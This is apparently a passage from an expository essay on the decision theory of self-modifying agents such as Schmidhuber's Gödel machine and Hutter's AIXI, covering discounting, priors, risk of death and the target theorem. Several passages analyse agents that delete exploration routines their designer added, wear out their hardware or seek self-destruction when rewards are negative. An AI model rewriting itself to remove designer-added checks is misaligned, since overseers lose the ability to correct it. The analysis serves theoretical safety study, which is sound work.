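d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t), for all t from k onwards

The agent may scale all its remaining weights up or down as it ages, but it must keep their ratios the same. A fixed lifetime passes this test, and so does quadratic discounting, because its weights depend on the date, not the delay. Among schemes in which the weight depends only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent one, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955. The gym-goer needs only one rewrite because fixing its present weights for all future dates keeps their ratios the same, so it has no further reason to change them.

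A horizon that moves with the agent, such as "the next 100 steps", fails the test, although a fixed one, such as "until step 100", passes. Game-playing programs often use moving horizons because they can't search to the end of the game. Suppose Hutter's lazy agent counts rewards only from the present step and the next. At every step, it finds that acting at the next step would give slightly more reward than acting now, so it keeps planning to wait one step and never acts. With geometric discounting and γ = 0.95, the same agent acts at step 5 and gets a reward of 0.8.

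Lamont and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their simulated world. With κ = 1.8, their hyperbolic agent planned at each of 200 steps to take one more small reward and then start on the long path, but it took the small reward every time. They found no such reversals at the other values of κ they tried, so in this environment the problem appeared only when the two options were close in value. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights shift only slightly between steps can lose only a little by changing its plans, so small rounding errors in a consistent scheme do little harm.

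An inconsistent agent that can't rewrite itself can treat its future selves as other players in a game and choose the best action given what they will do. *Time Consistent Discounting* proves that a stable solution to this game always exists under mild conditions, but there may be several. In a version of the lazy-agent problem, one solution earns 1/2 and another earns 2/3. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) avoids the difficulty by giving its agents a fixed lifetime and working out their decisions recursively. Another advantage of a consistent scheme is that a self-modifying agent has no reason to spend time and effort binding its later self.

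### Average reward per step

Another way to deal with an endless life is to maximise the long-run average:

average reward = limit, as m grows, of (1/m) × (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(m))

In the running example, the old program averages 1 and the rewrite averages 1.2, so the rewrite beats keeping the old program forever, even if the pause lasts a million steps. Likewise, the machine that builds faster hardware should accept any permanent increase in income, however small the increase and however long the construction takes.

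Hutter shows that no finite initial stretch of rewards affects the long-run average. This brings back the problem with constant delays that Schmidhuber wanted his utility function to solve. The enormous set-up phase of AIXI(t,l) would not lower the average, provided it ended eventually. An agent that maximizes the average also has no reason to hurry. If a Gödel machine can make the same rewrite tomorrow, waiting has the same utility as switching today, so the machine can't prove that switching now is strictly better.

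The average may not exist, either. Suppose the agent receives 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four steps, 0 for eight steps, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever, so it has no limit.

Hutter's main theorem relates the average reward to the discounted value, scaled so that the remaining weights add up to 1. If the average and the scaled value both converge as the agent gets older, they converge to the same limit. This holds for any sequence of bounded rewards, provided that the weights never increase over time. But the theorem concerns the distant future of a given sequence, so it doesn't determine which sequence an agent should choose now. With γ = 0.95, the agent in the running example refuses the rewrite and earns 1 per step forever, although both measures would eventually have reached 1.2 if it had accepted.

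### When a rewrite changes the agent's lifetime

If an agent's lifetime is fixed, adding the same number to every reward doesn't change its choices. For example, adding 5 to each of 100 rewards raises every program's total by 500. Choices also stay the same with infinite discounted sums, because every sum rises by 5/(1 − γ).

Subtracting the same amount from every reward can change which program the agent prefers if the agent can change how long it lives. In the earlier example, the old program earned a total of 100 over 100 steps, while the program that wore out the hardware earned 2 per step for 40 steps, a total of 80. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward reduces these totals to 50 and 60. The differences between rewards are the same as before, but the agent now prefers the program that wears out its hardware.

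Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give an example with a safe action that earns 1 per step and a dangerous one that earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the run each time, before the reward arrives. If rewards at successive steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing the safe action is worth 1 and always choosing the dangerous one is worth 2/3. If the designer subtracts 0.75 from both rewards, the safe action is worth 0.25 and the dangerous one about 0.42, so the dangerous action becomes the better choice.

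A fixed discount factor can hide these effects if it stands for the risk of death. An agent with a 2% risk per step has an average life of 50 steps, and a rewrite that halved the risk would raise this to 100. But if the designer represents the risk with a fixed γ = 0.98, the rewrite appears to bring no benefit. For an agent that can repair itself, the designer should therefore include the risk in the model of the environment, where the agent's actions can affect it.

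### Death and the sign of rewards

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this problem for AIXI, an idealised learner with unlimited computing power on which AIXI(t,l) is based. The probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next inputs can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that no input arrives and the agent dies:

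chance of death = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action), summed over all possible inputs e

Here ν is the agent's model of the environment. If ν assigns probability 0.6 to one input, 0.3 to another and 0 to all others, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent dies at that step.

They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this missing probability exactly like a chance of entering a state with a reward of 0 at every later step. Nobody has to program that zero, because the sum of rewards has no more terms after death. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain immediate death if its rewards are never negative and it can still earn some reward by living. If all its rewards are negative, it will choose certain immediate death whenever it can.

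Schmidhuber's sum has the same property. Suppose an agent has 100 steps left and receives −1 per step, for a total of −100. One rewrite takes 10 steps and then halves the penalty, for a total of −10 − 45 = −55. Another has a bug that permanently crashes the machine after 5 steps, for a total of −5. By this measure, the crash is a much greater improvement than the first rewrite, and halting immediately is better still, with a total of 0. If the designer adds 2 to every reward, the totals become 100 for the old program, 145 for the first rewrite, 5 for the crash and 0 for halting.

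A designer could accidentally create this problem by penalising computation. If a task takes 100 steps, with a penalty of 1 per step and a reward of 50 at the end, completing it brings a total of −50, so the machine would do better to switch itself off.

One remedy is to give death an explicit reward and shift it along with all the others. If a life could last at most 100 steps, for example, the designer could add the same constant to all 100, including any that remain after an early death, so that every program's total changes by the same amount. The designer still has to decide how bad death is compared with an ordinary bad step, and using zero by default does not settle that.

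Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. An agent that wanted to die would destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of continuing to improve itself. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that it would be difficult to give it a safe way to self-destruct. The formula supports this concern because it gives the agent a reason to die quickly but no reason to avoid damaging anything else.

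Their interpretation of the missing probability is also disputed. AIXI considers every program that might be generating its inputs, including some that stop producing predictions. Wyeth and Hutter argue that the probability lost this way can equally well represent ignorance about what comes next, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match the chance of death. This objection applies to AIXI's estimate of the risk but doesn't affect the examples above, in which the machine really does stop.

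Even an agent that represents death correctly has trouble learning how likely it is. Suppose an agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that its rewrites are safe and a 50% chance that each one has a 10% risk of killing it. After surviving 20 rewrites, it will think there is about an 11% chance that they are dangerous. If they are dangerous, only about 12% of such agents will survive that long, but every survivor will have become more confident that rewriting is safe. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this result for AIXI, whose estimate of its risk of dying along the path it actually takes tends to zero even when the true risk does not.

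## What does "expected" mean when the environment is unknown?

The examples so far gave the probabilities, such as a 5% chance that a rewrite fails. In Schmidhuber's formula, the probabilities come from μ, which describes how the environment responds, and the agent knows only that μ belongs to a set M. A rewrite's expected reward may differ between members of M, and the formula doesn't specify which value the agent should use.

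### Better everywhere or better on average

Suppose M contains two environments, A and B. The old program in the running example earns 1 per step in both. The rewrite still takes 10 of the remaining 100 steps. The new program then earns 1.2 per step in A and 0.9 in B, for totals of 108 and 81.

On a strict reading of the formula, a rewrite is an improvement only if it has the higher expected reward under every μ in M. The agent then rejects this rewrite, because its expected reward in B is 19 lower. The formula can also be read as an average, in which case the agent gives each environment a prior probability and compares the averages. If A has probability p, the rewrite's average is 108p + 81(1 − p), which is more than 100 when p is above 19/27, or about 0.70.

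Schmidhuber's paper contains support for both readings. The strict one follows because, if the axioms state only that μ is in M, anything proved about μ must hold for every member of M. Schmidhuber gives a sample theorem that begins "for all μ in M". It concerns a machine with certain bits in its memory and input and more than 15,597 steps left to live. At some step within that stretch, a particular six-bit pattern has a probability above 0.998 of appearing in the machine's input.

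Yet Schmidhuber goes on to describe μ as an "axiomatized prior distribution", which suggests averaging. His example of a petrol-burning robot suggests the same, because he assumes that its surroundings come from the Speed Prior, a specific probability distribution over possible worlds, which supplies the weights for an average. A shorter conference version, *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, keeps the Speed Prior but omits the "for all μ" theorem.

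The two readings agree if M has only one member. A designer who wants the agent to average can therefore write the prior into the axioms and use the weighted average of all the candidate environments as the single μ. The proof machinery works the same way in both cases, so the designer can choose either reading.

The strict reading has the odd consequence that the agent keeps whichever program it starts with. Suppose it had started with the new program and could return to the old one by pausing for 10 steps. Keeping the new program would earn 120 in A and 90 in B, while going back would earn 90 in both. Going back is better in neither environment, so the agent keeps the new program. This happens because the strict reading leaves the two programs unranked, which violates the completeness axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

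The strict reading differs from maximising the worst case. Suppose an old program earned 100 in environment A and 50 in environment B, and a rewrite earned 90 in A and 60 in B. An agent maximising the worst case would accept the rewrite, because its lowest reward would rise from 50 to 60. An agent following the strict reading would refuse it, because it earns less in A.

### Hidden states

The formula also takes the state of the environment, Env, as given, although the agent usually sees only part of it. Suppose the agent knows exactly how its world works, but the rewrite depends on a second processor that another user may be occupying. The new program earns 1.2 per step if the processor is free and 0.9 if it is busy. From what it has seen so far, the agent assigns a probability of 0.6 to the processor being free. The rewrite is then worth 0.6 × 108 + 0.4 × 81 = 97.2, so the agent keeps the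 old program.

A temperature sensor could change its mind. Suppose the sensor reads "cool" 80% of the time when the processor is free and 30% of the time when it is busy. After a cool reading, the probability that the processor is free rises to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.8

and the rewrite is worth 102.6, so the agent accepts it. After a warm reading the probability falls to 0.3 and the rewrite is worth 89.1. This is Bayes' rule: the agent multiplies the weight of each possibility by the probability which that possibility gave to what actually happened, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. An agent that can't see the state of its world averages over whatever its history leaves open.

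In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter models an environment as a rule that gives the probability of the next input after every history, with no hidden states. A busy processor and an unfamiliar law of physics are therefore the same kind of possibility, because each matters only through the inputs it makes likely. In practice they differ because a law stays the same, whereas the processor may become free when another user logs off. Evidence about a hidden state can therefore go out of date.

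If the designer's axioms state how often the processor is busy, every μ in M includes that probability, and the agent averages over it even on the strict reading. But on that reading the agent can't average across the members of M, and evidence about which member is correct helps only when it rules one out completely. A cool temperature measurement that is merely more likely under one member than another changes nothing, however many times the sensor repeats it.

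### What an experiment is worth

Schmidhuber remarks that an experiment can have a higher expected utility than no experiment, even if its result later favors carrying on as before. In the example of environments A and B, with a probability of 0.6 for A, suppose the agent runs a test that takes two steps, earns nothing and reveals which environment it is in. It then has 98 steps left. In A it makes the rewrite and earns 88 × 1.2 = 105.6. In B it keeps the old program and earns 98.

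| Choice | Total in A (60%) | Total in B (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old program | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Rewrite without testing | 108 | 81 | 97.2 |
| Test, then choose | 105.6 | 98 | 102.56 |

Testing has the highest average, although there is a 40% chance that the agent will learn it was already right and be 2 worse off. Testing is still worthwhile if it takes up to four steps. At five steps, the average falls to 99.2 and the agent does better not to test.

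With a free and instant test, the average would be 0.6 × 108 + 0.4 × 100 = 104.8, so information about A and B can be worth at most 4.8 to this agent. Hutter proves in general that the best average an agent can reach without knowing its environment is never higher than the average of the best it could do in each environment if it knew which it was in. In this example, the gap is widest near the break-even probability of 0.70, where the information would be worth about 5.6, and it shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of its environment.

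On the strict reading, the agent runs the test only if testing is better under every μ in M. It never does, because in B the test lowers the total from 100 to 98. For the same reason, it would skip a test that takes a single step and would save a great deal in A. Schmidhuber's remark about experiments therefore fits the averaging reading much better, unless the uncertainty is part of μ itself, as it is with the busy processor.

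### Simple worlds and fast worlds

An agent that averages over possible environments needs a prior to weight them. A traditional choice is to give simpler environments more weight. The Kolmogorov complexity K(ν) of an environment ν is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Hutter weights ν in proportion to 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose A and B are the only candidates. If A's shortest program is one bit shorter than B's, A has a probability of 2/3, which is below the 0.70 threshold, so the agent keeps its old program. If A's is two bits shorter, the probability is 4/5 and the agent makes the rewrite. But the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, and changing the language could easily reverse a two-bit difference.

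The choice of language used to define the prior hardly matters for pure prediction. Ray Solomonoff introduced this kind of prior in the 1960s to predict sequences of bits. The number of mistakes his method makes on a sequence that a computer could generate is at most a multiple of the sequence's complexity, so a different language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. The next bit arrives whatever the predictor guessed, and a bad prior gradually loses its influence. An agent that acts has no such guarantee, because its actions affect what it observes.

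Solomonoff's prior also ignores how long a program runs. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that it gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. A program that takes longer than the age of the universe to produce its output still counts as simple if it is short. The Speed Prior gives such data a low probability. Schmidhuber says this gives the petrol-burning robot a computable strategy for making nearly optimal predictions, whereas Solomonoff's method is not computable.

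A computable prior can still take too long to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) proves that no algorithm computes Schmidhuber's prior in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the data. It also proves that this prior predicts well if the data come from a deterministic process computable in polynomial time, but leaves open how well it predicts data with genuine randomness. The paper's own variant is proved to predict well in many random cases too, but computing it takes doubly exponential time in general. Even if the running time grew only as 2ⁿ, a history of 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ operations. The robot burns petrol while it computes, so in practice it would have to settle for a rougher prediction than its prior would give.

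### AIXI, or averaging over everything

Hutter's AIXI takes averaging as far as it will go. Its M contains every environment that a computer could simulate or at least approximate from below, and it combines them into a single mixture:

ξ(inputs | actions) = Σ w(ν) × ν(inputs | actions), summed over all ν in M

The prior weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)). AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected reward under ξ. To choose its next action, it works through every possible sequence of future actions and inputs up to its horizon, averaging over inputs and picking the best action at each point. It doesn't need a separate rule for when to experiment, because the average already includes the value of information, as in the table above. Nobody can build such an agent, but theorists use it as a standard of comparison.

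*From AGI to ASI* (2026) states that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when rewards are averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may do better in a particular environment. For example, a chess program will do better than AIXI in early games because AIXI needs some of those games to find out that it is playing chess.

Hutter looked for guarantees that hold in each environment separately, and proved two. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment in M and strictly better in at least one. The policy that maximises the average always has this property. Since every weight is above zero, a rival that matched it everywhere and beat it somewhere would have a higher average, but no policy can have a higher average. A refinement of this result shows that a rival's weighted gain can never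 exceed its weighted loss. Suppose A has a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2, so that the averaging agent makes the rewrite. A rival that keeps the old program gains 19 in B and loses 8 in A, which is a weighted gain of 3.8 and a weighted loss of 6.4.

The other guarantee is about learning. A policy is self-optimizing if, in every environment in M, its average reward per step approaches the best achievable average as its lifetime grows. Hutter proved that if some policy is self-optimizing for M, then the policy that maximises the mixture average is too. The result requires nothing else of M and holds for any prior that gives every member some weight.

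The condition can fail, however. Suppose that in one environment pressing the left button first brings a reward of 1 forever and pressing the right button first brings 0 forever, while in another the buttons are swapped. Whichever button an agent presses first, it gets 0 forever in one of the two environments, so no policy is self-optimizing for a set that contains both. Hutter gives a positive example in which the agent can see the environment's state and some policy keeps returning to every state, so the agent can recover from any mistake. There, an agent with m steps to live can act at random for roughly m^(2/3) steps and then exploit what it has learned. With a million steps to live, it would explore for about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its life. If the agent discounts future rewards, its effective horizon must also grow without limit, which happens with quadratic discounting but not with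 geometric discounting.

Self-modification is hard to reconcile with the assumption that no mistake is permanent. Even if the environment allows recovery from any mistake, an agent that deletes its own ability to learn can't make use of that.

### Priors that stop exploration for good

The set of all computable environments includes the two environments with swapped buttons and many worse ones, so the learning guarantee doesn't apply to AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that most of AIXI's remaining guarantees depend on the prior.

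The main construction, the dogmatic prior, starts with any computable policy, however poor. It adds a hypothesis under which the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. It then assigns this hypothesis a very large weight.

In the running example, the policy could be "never rewrite yourself". Suppose the agent assigns 90% probability to the hypothesis that any rewrite ends all its income. The rewrite would otherwise bring 108, so its expected reward is 0.1 × 108 = 10.8, compared with 100 for the old program, and the agent leaves its code alone. As long as it does, the normal world and the threatening one produce the same inputs, so the agent never receives evidence against the threat and the probability stays at 90%.

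Leike and Hutter prove that for every computable policy and every ε above zero, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as its expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is above ε. The prior does this by making it likely that any deviation leads to zero reward forever. With ε = 0.01, this threat has a probability of about 99%. In one example, AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the prior makes it follow a policy that gets every third bit right, AIXI keeps earning an average of 1/3 per step, while an agent that tossed a coin would average 1/2. An agent that looks only one step ahead is an exception, because threats about the distant future cannot deter it.

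Such a prior need not look extreme, because one can describe it as an ordinary simplicity prior in an unusual programming language. For ε = 0.01, any program written in the original language needs only about 7 extra bits to run in this one. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the proof to sets of environments that don't include the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that adds a threat and has a much higher weight.

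A second construction applies to agents with a fixed lifetime, like Schmidhuber's. Suppose a hidden coin toss at each step determines whether the agent's two possible actions swap their effects. The tosses are independent, so past experience doesn't help, and every action has the same expected reward. Leike and Hutter build a universal prior that has this effect for the agent's whole life. All policies are then equally good, so no change of behaviour can count as an improvement. They accept that this prior is unnatural. In the language behind it, even the shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps, and a longer lifetime would need a different language.

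They also show that when M contains all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. For any policy and any rival that eventually acts differently, some computable environment leads both to the point where they first differ, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent acts as the policy does there and 0 forever if it doesn't. The rival gets less reward in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them.

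This result is a serious problem for the strict reading, which accepts a rewrite only if it is better in every environment in M. Schmidhuber's examples of M include the set of all computable distributions. For that M, any rewrite that changes the agent's behaviour fails, because some environment gives less reward for the new behaviour. The machine could accept only rewrites that keep its behaviour the same and reduce a penalty for computation. A designer who knows little about the world therefore has to choose between an agent that almost never changes and an agent that relies on a prior.

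### Can the designer repair a bad prior?

Leike and Hutter prove that bad priors exist, but a sensible designer wouldn't necessarily choose one. Under any universal prior, AIXI's estimate of the reward it will get from its own policy also becomes accurate in the long run. But it may never learn how much reward it would get from a different policy. A self-modifying agent most needs this second estimate, because when it considers rewriting itself, it is considering whether to follow a different policy.

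One reply is to look for a natural programming language and use the prior that goes with it. Markus Müller tried to define one by finding which languages take the shortest programs to imitate in other languages, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist. A designer could require a language with a short translation to and from some standard one, but would then have to choose the standard.

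Another reply is to make the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were the true one. An agent that assigns 90% probability to the threat against rewriting would ignore the threat about one time in ten, and if nothing terrible happened, it would stop believing the threat. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp instead adds bursts of deliberate exploration to an agent that otherwise maximises its expected reward.

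Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent, however it explores, can come to act optimally in every computable environment. For some ways of discounting, an agent can meet a weaker standard, which requires that its shortfall from the best achievable value, averaged over time, tends to zero. BayesExp does so whatever the programming language. But an agent can also meet this standard by falling into a trap where it can no longer earn any reward, because every action is then optimal. BayesExp also has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Leike and Hutter conclude that it isn't clear what a good standard would be.

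A self-modifying agent may also delete exploration that its designer added. The policy that maximises expected reward under the agent's prior already includes every experiment whose expected benefit, by that prior, exceeds the reward it gives up, so any additional exploration lowers u. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.6 to environment A and uses Thompson sampling to make a single, final choice about the rewrite. It makes the rewrite 60% of the time, for an average total of 0.6 × 97.2 + 0.4 × 100 = 98.32, whereas always keeping the old program yields 100. If the agent can prove this, deleting the sampling routine counts as an improvement. A designer who adds exploration to correct for a bad prior would therefore have to protect it from the agent or change the utility function.

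### When the probabilities themselves are missing

A prior requires a definite probability for every possibility, and a designer may have no basis for choosing one. An intermediate approach gives the agent a range of probabilities and has it judge each rewrite by the least favourable one. If the probability of environment A lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the rewrite is worth between 94.5 and 105.3, and a cautious agent refuses it because 94.5 is less than 100. If the range is 0.75 to 0.9, the lowest value is 101.25 and the agent accepts. The rule reduces to ordinary averaging when the range is a single number, and to the worst case over environments when the range is 0 to 1. Unlike the strict reading, this rule ranks every pair of programs.

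The probabilities AIXI assigns to possible futures can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as a chance of death. If it represents ignorance instead, the agent's beliefs amount to a set of distributions, one for each way of assigning the missing probability to possible futures. Wyeth and Hutter calculate a policy's value with the Choquet integral, a generalised average for probabilities that don't add up to 1. For bounded utilities, this value equals the policy's lowest expected utility across the set.

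Suppose an agent has 100 steps left, with rewards between −1 and 1. For a given policy, its model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a total reward of 100 and 0.3 to a total of 50, and makes no prediction for the remaining 0.1. If the missing 0.1 means immediate death, the policy is worth 60 + 15 + 0 = 75. If it means ignorance and the agent assumes the worst, the policy is worth 60 + 15 − 10 = 65. Solomonoff's remedy roughly ignores the hypotheses that make no prediction and scales up the rest, which gives 75/0.9, or about 83. An agent with a safe alternative worth 70 would take it only if it treated the missing 0.1 as ignorance and assumed the worst.

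If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst future after the predictions stop is one with no further reward, which gives the same total reward as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's standard value is then a special case of their rule. They don't claim that this justifies the pessimism. Ignorance alone gives an agent no reason to expect the worst, and they suggest that a well-founded way of rescaling the probabilities might be better.

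The rule also doesn't always make an agent careful. In their example, a safe action earns 1 and a dangerous one earns 2 but may end the run. Since 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, the worst that can follow the end of the predictions is a reward of 1 at every step, which is as good as the safe action. The rule therefore raises the value of always choosing the dangerous action from 2/3 to 4/3, while always choosing the safe one is worth 1, so the pessimistic agent chooses the dangerous action.

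## When does a rewrite count as an improvement?

Once the designer has chosen a horizon, a prior and a treatment of risk, the utility function u gives a value to every situation the machine can be in, but the machine still needs a rule for accepting or rejecting a rewrite. The Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only if it is worth more than keeping the old program and continuing to search for something better. This rule is stricter than simply comparing the new program with the old one. The simple comparison accepts the rewrite in the running example because 108 is more than 100.

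### The target theorem

The machine's memory contains a bit called switchbit, which stays at 0 until the machine decides to rewrite itself. The target theorem compares two versions of the machine's state at a time t₁ that differ only in this bit:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)]

The left side is the machine's expected reward from t₁ onwards if the candidate program takes over, and the right side is its expected reward if the current program continues.

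The machine only has to prove which number is larger, not calculate either one. For example, Schmidhuber suggests that if doubling the speed of one of the proof searcher's subroutines takes negligible time compared with the machine's lifetime, it may be easy to prove that the change is worth that time. But the proof must cover every state of the machine and its environment that the axioms and the machine's observations leave open.

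### From search to switch

The searcher tests short programs called proof techniques, each of which tries to write a proof. Every technique has a prior probability, which is higher for shorter programs. The search runs in phases, and in phase i the searcher runs each technique whose probability P is at least 2^(−i), for at most 2^i × P steps. A technique with a probability of 1/8 gets one step in phase 3 and 128 steps in phase 10. The step limit keeps a technique that never finishes from blocking the others.

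A technique can add a line to its proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording an observation of the machine's own memory, such as "bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at step 7,775,555". Observations are useful because running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it will output. Some parts of memory change while the machine reads them, so a fixed routine first checks that the bits won't change during the reading and then attaches the time.

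When a technique has finished, it calls an instruction named check(), which works as follows:

1. It tests whether the last line of the proof has the form of the target theorem.
2. It estimates whether the machine can finish the remaining checks before t₁. If not, it stops and the search continues.
3. It sets switchbit to 1.
4. It waits until the clock has passed t₁ and then hands control to the candidate program.

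The theorem has to name a future time because checking takes time, and a rewrite that is worthwhile now may not be worthwhile later. Suppose the agent's last step is step 1,000, and at step 880 a technique proves that the rewrite in the running example is an improvement at t₁ = 900. If the checks take 15 steps, the agent is ready at step 895 and waits until step 900. If they take 30, they would finish too late, so check() abandons the attempt and the searcher has to prove a new theorem with a later t₁. The rewrite is an improvement only if more than 60 steps remain, so the theorem is false for any t₁ of 940 or later.

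### The cost and value of waiting

If switchbit stays at 0, the whole current program keeps running, including its proof searcher. The right side of the target theorem therefore includes the reward from any better rewrite the searcher would find later.

Suppose that 5 more steps of search, still earning 1 per step, would turn up a rewrite that also takes 10 steps but then earns 1.4 per step. The agent's main options are:

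| Choice with 100 steps left | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Keep the old program and never rewrite | 100 |
| Make the 1.2 rewrite now | 90 × 1.2 = 108 |
| Make the 1.2 rewrite now, search for 5 steps, then make the 1.4 rewrite | 5 × 1.2 + 75 × 1.4 = 111 |
| Search for 5 steps, then make the 1.4 rewrite | 5 + 85 × 1.4 = 124 |

The 1.2 rewrite fails the test because the agent would lose too much by pausing twice, even if the new program would keep the searcher and so could also make the 1.4 rewrite.

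If the search for the 1.4 rewrite takes k steps, waiting is worth k + (90 − k) × 1.4, or 126 − 0.4k. Waiting is better only if this is more than 108, which requires k to be below 45.

The machine does not need to know that a better rewrite is coming. If waiting is worth 124, the target theorem for the 1.2 rewrite is false, so a machine with true axioms will not find a proof of it and will keep searching. If the machine could already work out which program it was going to find, it could switch to that program immediately and collect 90 × 1.4 = 126.

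The opposite case, where nothing better is coming, is harder. The machine still has to prove that carrying on is worth less than 108, which means proving something about everything its own searcher might do in the time left. Probabilities help only when the uncertainty comes from the environment. For example, the 1.4 rewrite might depend on a measurement due in 5 steps, with probability q of coming out right. If it comes out wrong, the agent can still make the 1.2 rewrite then, for a total of 5 + 85 × 1.2 = 107. Waiting is therefore worth 107 + 17q, so a 6% chance is enough to make waiting better. But the expectation in u averages over inputs from the environment. Once those inputs are fixed, what a deterministic searcher will find is a mathematical question, and the formula gives no probability for the answer.

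### The Global Optimality Theorem

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite the machine makes is "globally optimal" in the sense that starting the chosen program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The theorem assumes that the utility function can be stated formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they don't lead to a contradiction. It also relies on the machine's design, which lets the machine rewrite itself only by proving a target theorem.

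The proof is short. At t₁ the machine either switches or keeps searching, and continuing to search includes every candidate that the searcher would produce later. If waiting for one of those candidates were better, the target theorem would be false and the machine could not have proved it.

The last step requires the axioms to be true, not just consistent. An axiom stating that a new processor will never overheat may be false yet consistent with everything else the machine has been told. The machine could then prove without error that it should run the processor at full speed, and doing so could burn the processor out.

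The theorem also doesn't show that the chosen program is the best possible one. Suppose another program would earn 2 per step after the usual 10-step pause, for a total of 180, but the searcher would need 95 steps to find it, leaving too few steps even for the pause. If the searcher would find nothing else of use, the 1.2 rewrite passes the test, although a far better program exists. If a quicker searcher could find the better program in 20 steps, waiting would be worth 20 + 70 × 2 = 160, and the 1.2 rewrite would fail. So the worse the searcher is, the lower the standard a rewrite has to meet. Schmidhuber acknowledges this when he describes the optimality as relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. He puts it more strongly in his 2009 account, where he writes that the proof must have demonstrated the uselessness of searching for even better rewrites, but this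 is true only for the given searcher and the time it has left.

A designer can relax the target theorem by replacing "greater than" with "at least as great as". The machine then makes any change it can prove harmless, and a matching version of the optimality theorem holds. With exactly 60 steps left, for example, the 1.2 rewrite breaks even, so only the relaxed machine may make it. The relaxed machine may also move back and forth between equally good programs if switching loses no reward, because it no longer has to prove that a change is an improvement.

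### One proof for all later rewrites

A program that improves itself might damage its own ability to judge later improvements. A second program could supervise the first, but it would need a supervisor too. Schmidhuber argues that the Gödel machine needs no such hierarchy, because the same criterion covers every level. The utility of a rewrite includes all the reward that follows it, including reward gained or lost through later rewrites that the new program makes. If a new searcher would be faster but would eventually accept a disastrous change, the resulting loss already lowers the utility of switching to that searcher.

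To prove anything about its own future, the machine must contain a description of itself. This is possible because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code. Zhang and colleagues build on this idea, using Kleene's second recursion theorem, a result in computability theory, to construct a program that simulates its own code inside a virtual machine and uses the results to choose its modifications. They report a proof that this program is equivalent to a Gödel machine in the rewrites it makes, so that the optimality guarantee carries over. The guarantee would keep its conditions, including its dependence on the searcher. They find no evidence that today's large language models have the complete access to their own workings that the construction requires.

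Collapsing the levels still leaves the work of checking them, because a single proof must now cover the consequences of every later rewrite, most of which the machine has not yet generated.

### Which rewrites can pass?

Schmidhuber suggests that limited rewrites will often be easier to justify than total ones. In his example, which uses the relaxed target theorem, an agent with an empty fridge can prove that it should leave for the supermarket now, because any better plan would come too late. The proof doesn't need to cover the agent's plans for tomorrow.

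The machine may also store a useful theorem it has derived as a new axiom, so that later proofs can start from it. A designer can build in such theorems in advance, and Schmidhuber names the choice of which to include as a remaining practical question. The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the present one.

Deleting the proof searcher can also count as an improvement. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 unit of reward per step, by pressing a lever, and its proof searcher takes up every second step. With 100 steps left, it will press the lever 50 times. If it spends 2 steps deleting the searcher, it will press the lever 98 times. The proof that deletion is better is short because no later discovery could raise the reward above 1 per step. Schmidhuber doesn't expect this to happen often. In most environments, he expects the machine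 to speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs.

### Improvements that the machine cannot prove

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes arithmetic, and has axioms that a computer could list, then it leaves some true statements unprovable. Some of these statements may be target theorems, in which case the machine will ignore some rewrites that would have helped it.

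For example, suppose a program contains a slow routine that it needs only if it meets an even number that breaks Goldbach's conjecture. If no such number exists, the machine would gain by deleting the routine. But nobody has proved the conjecture, and it might not follow from the machine's axioms.

Rice's theorem, a related result, states that no procedure can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. Zhang and colleagues similarly report that no procedure can decide for every modification whether it is an improvement. Neither result rules out proofs in particular cases, and the Gödel machine only needs to be able to prove some cases.

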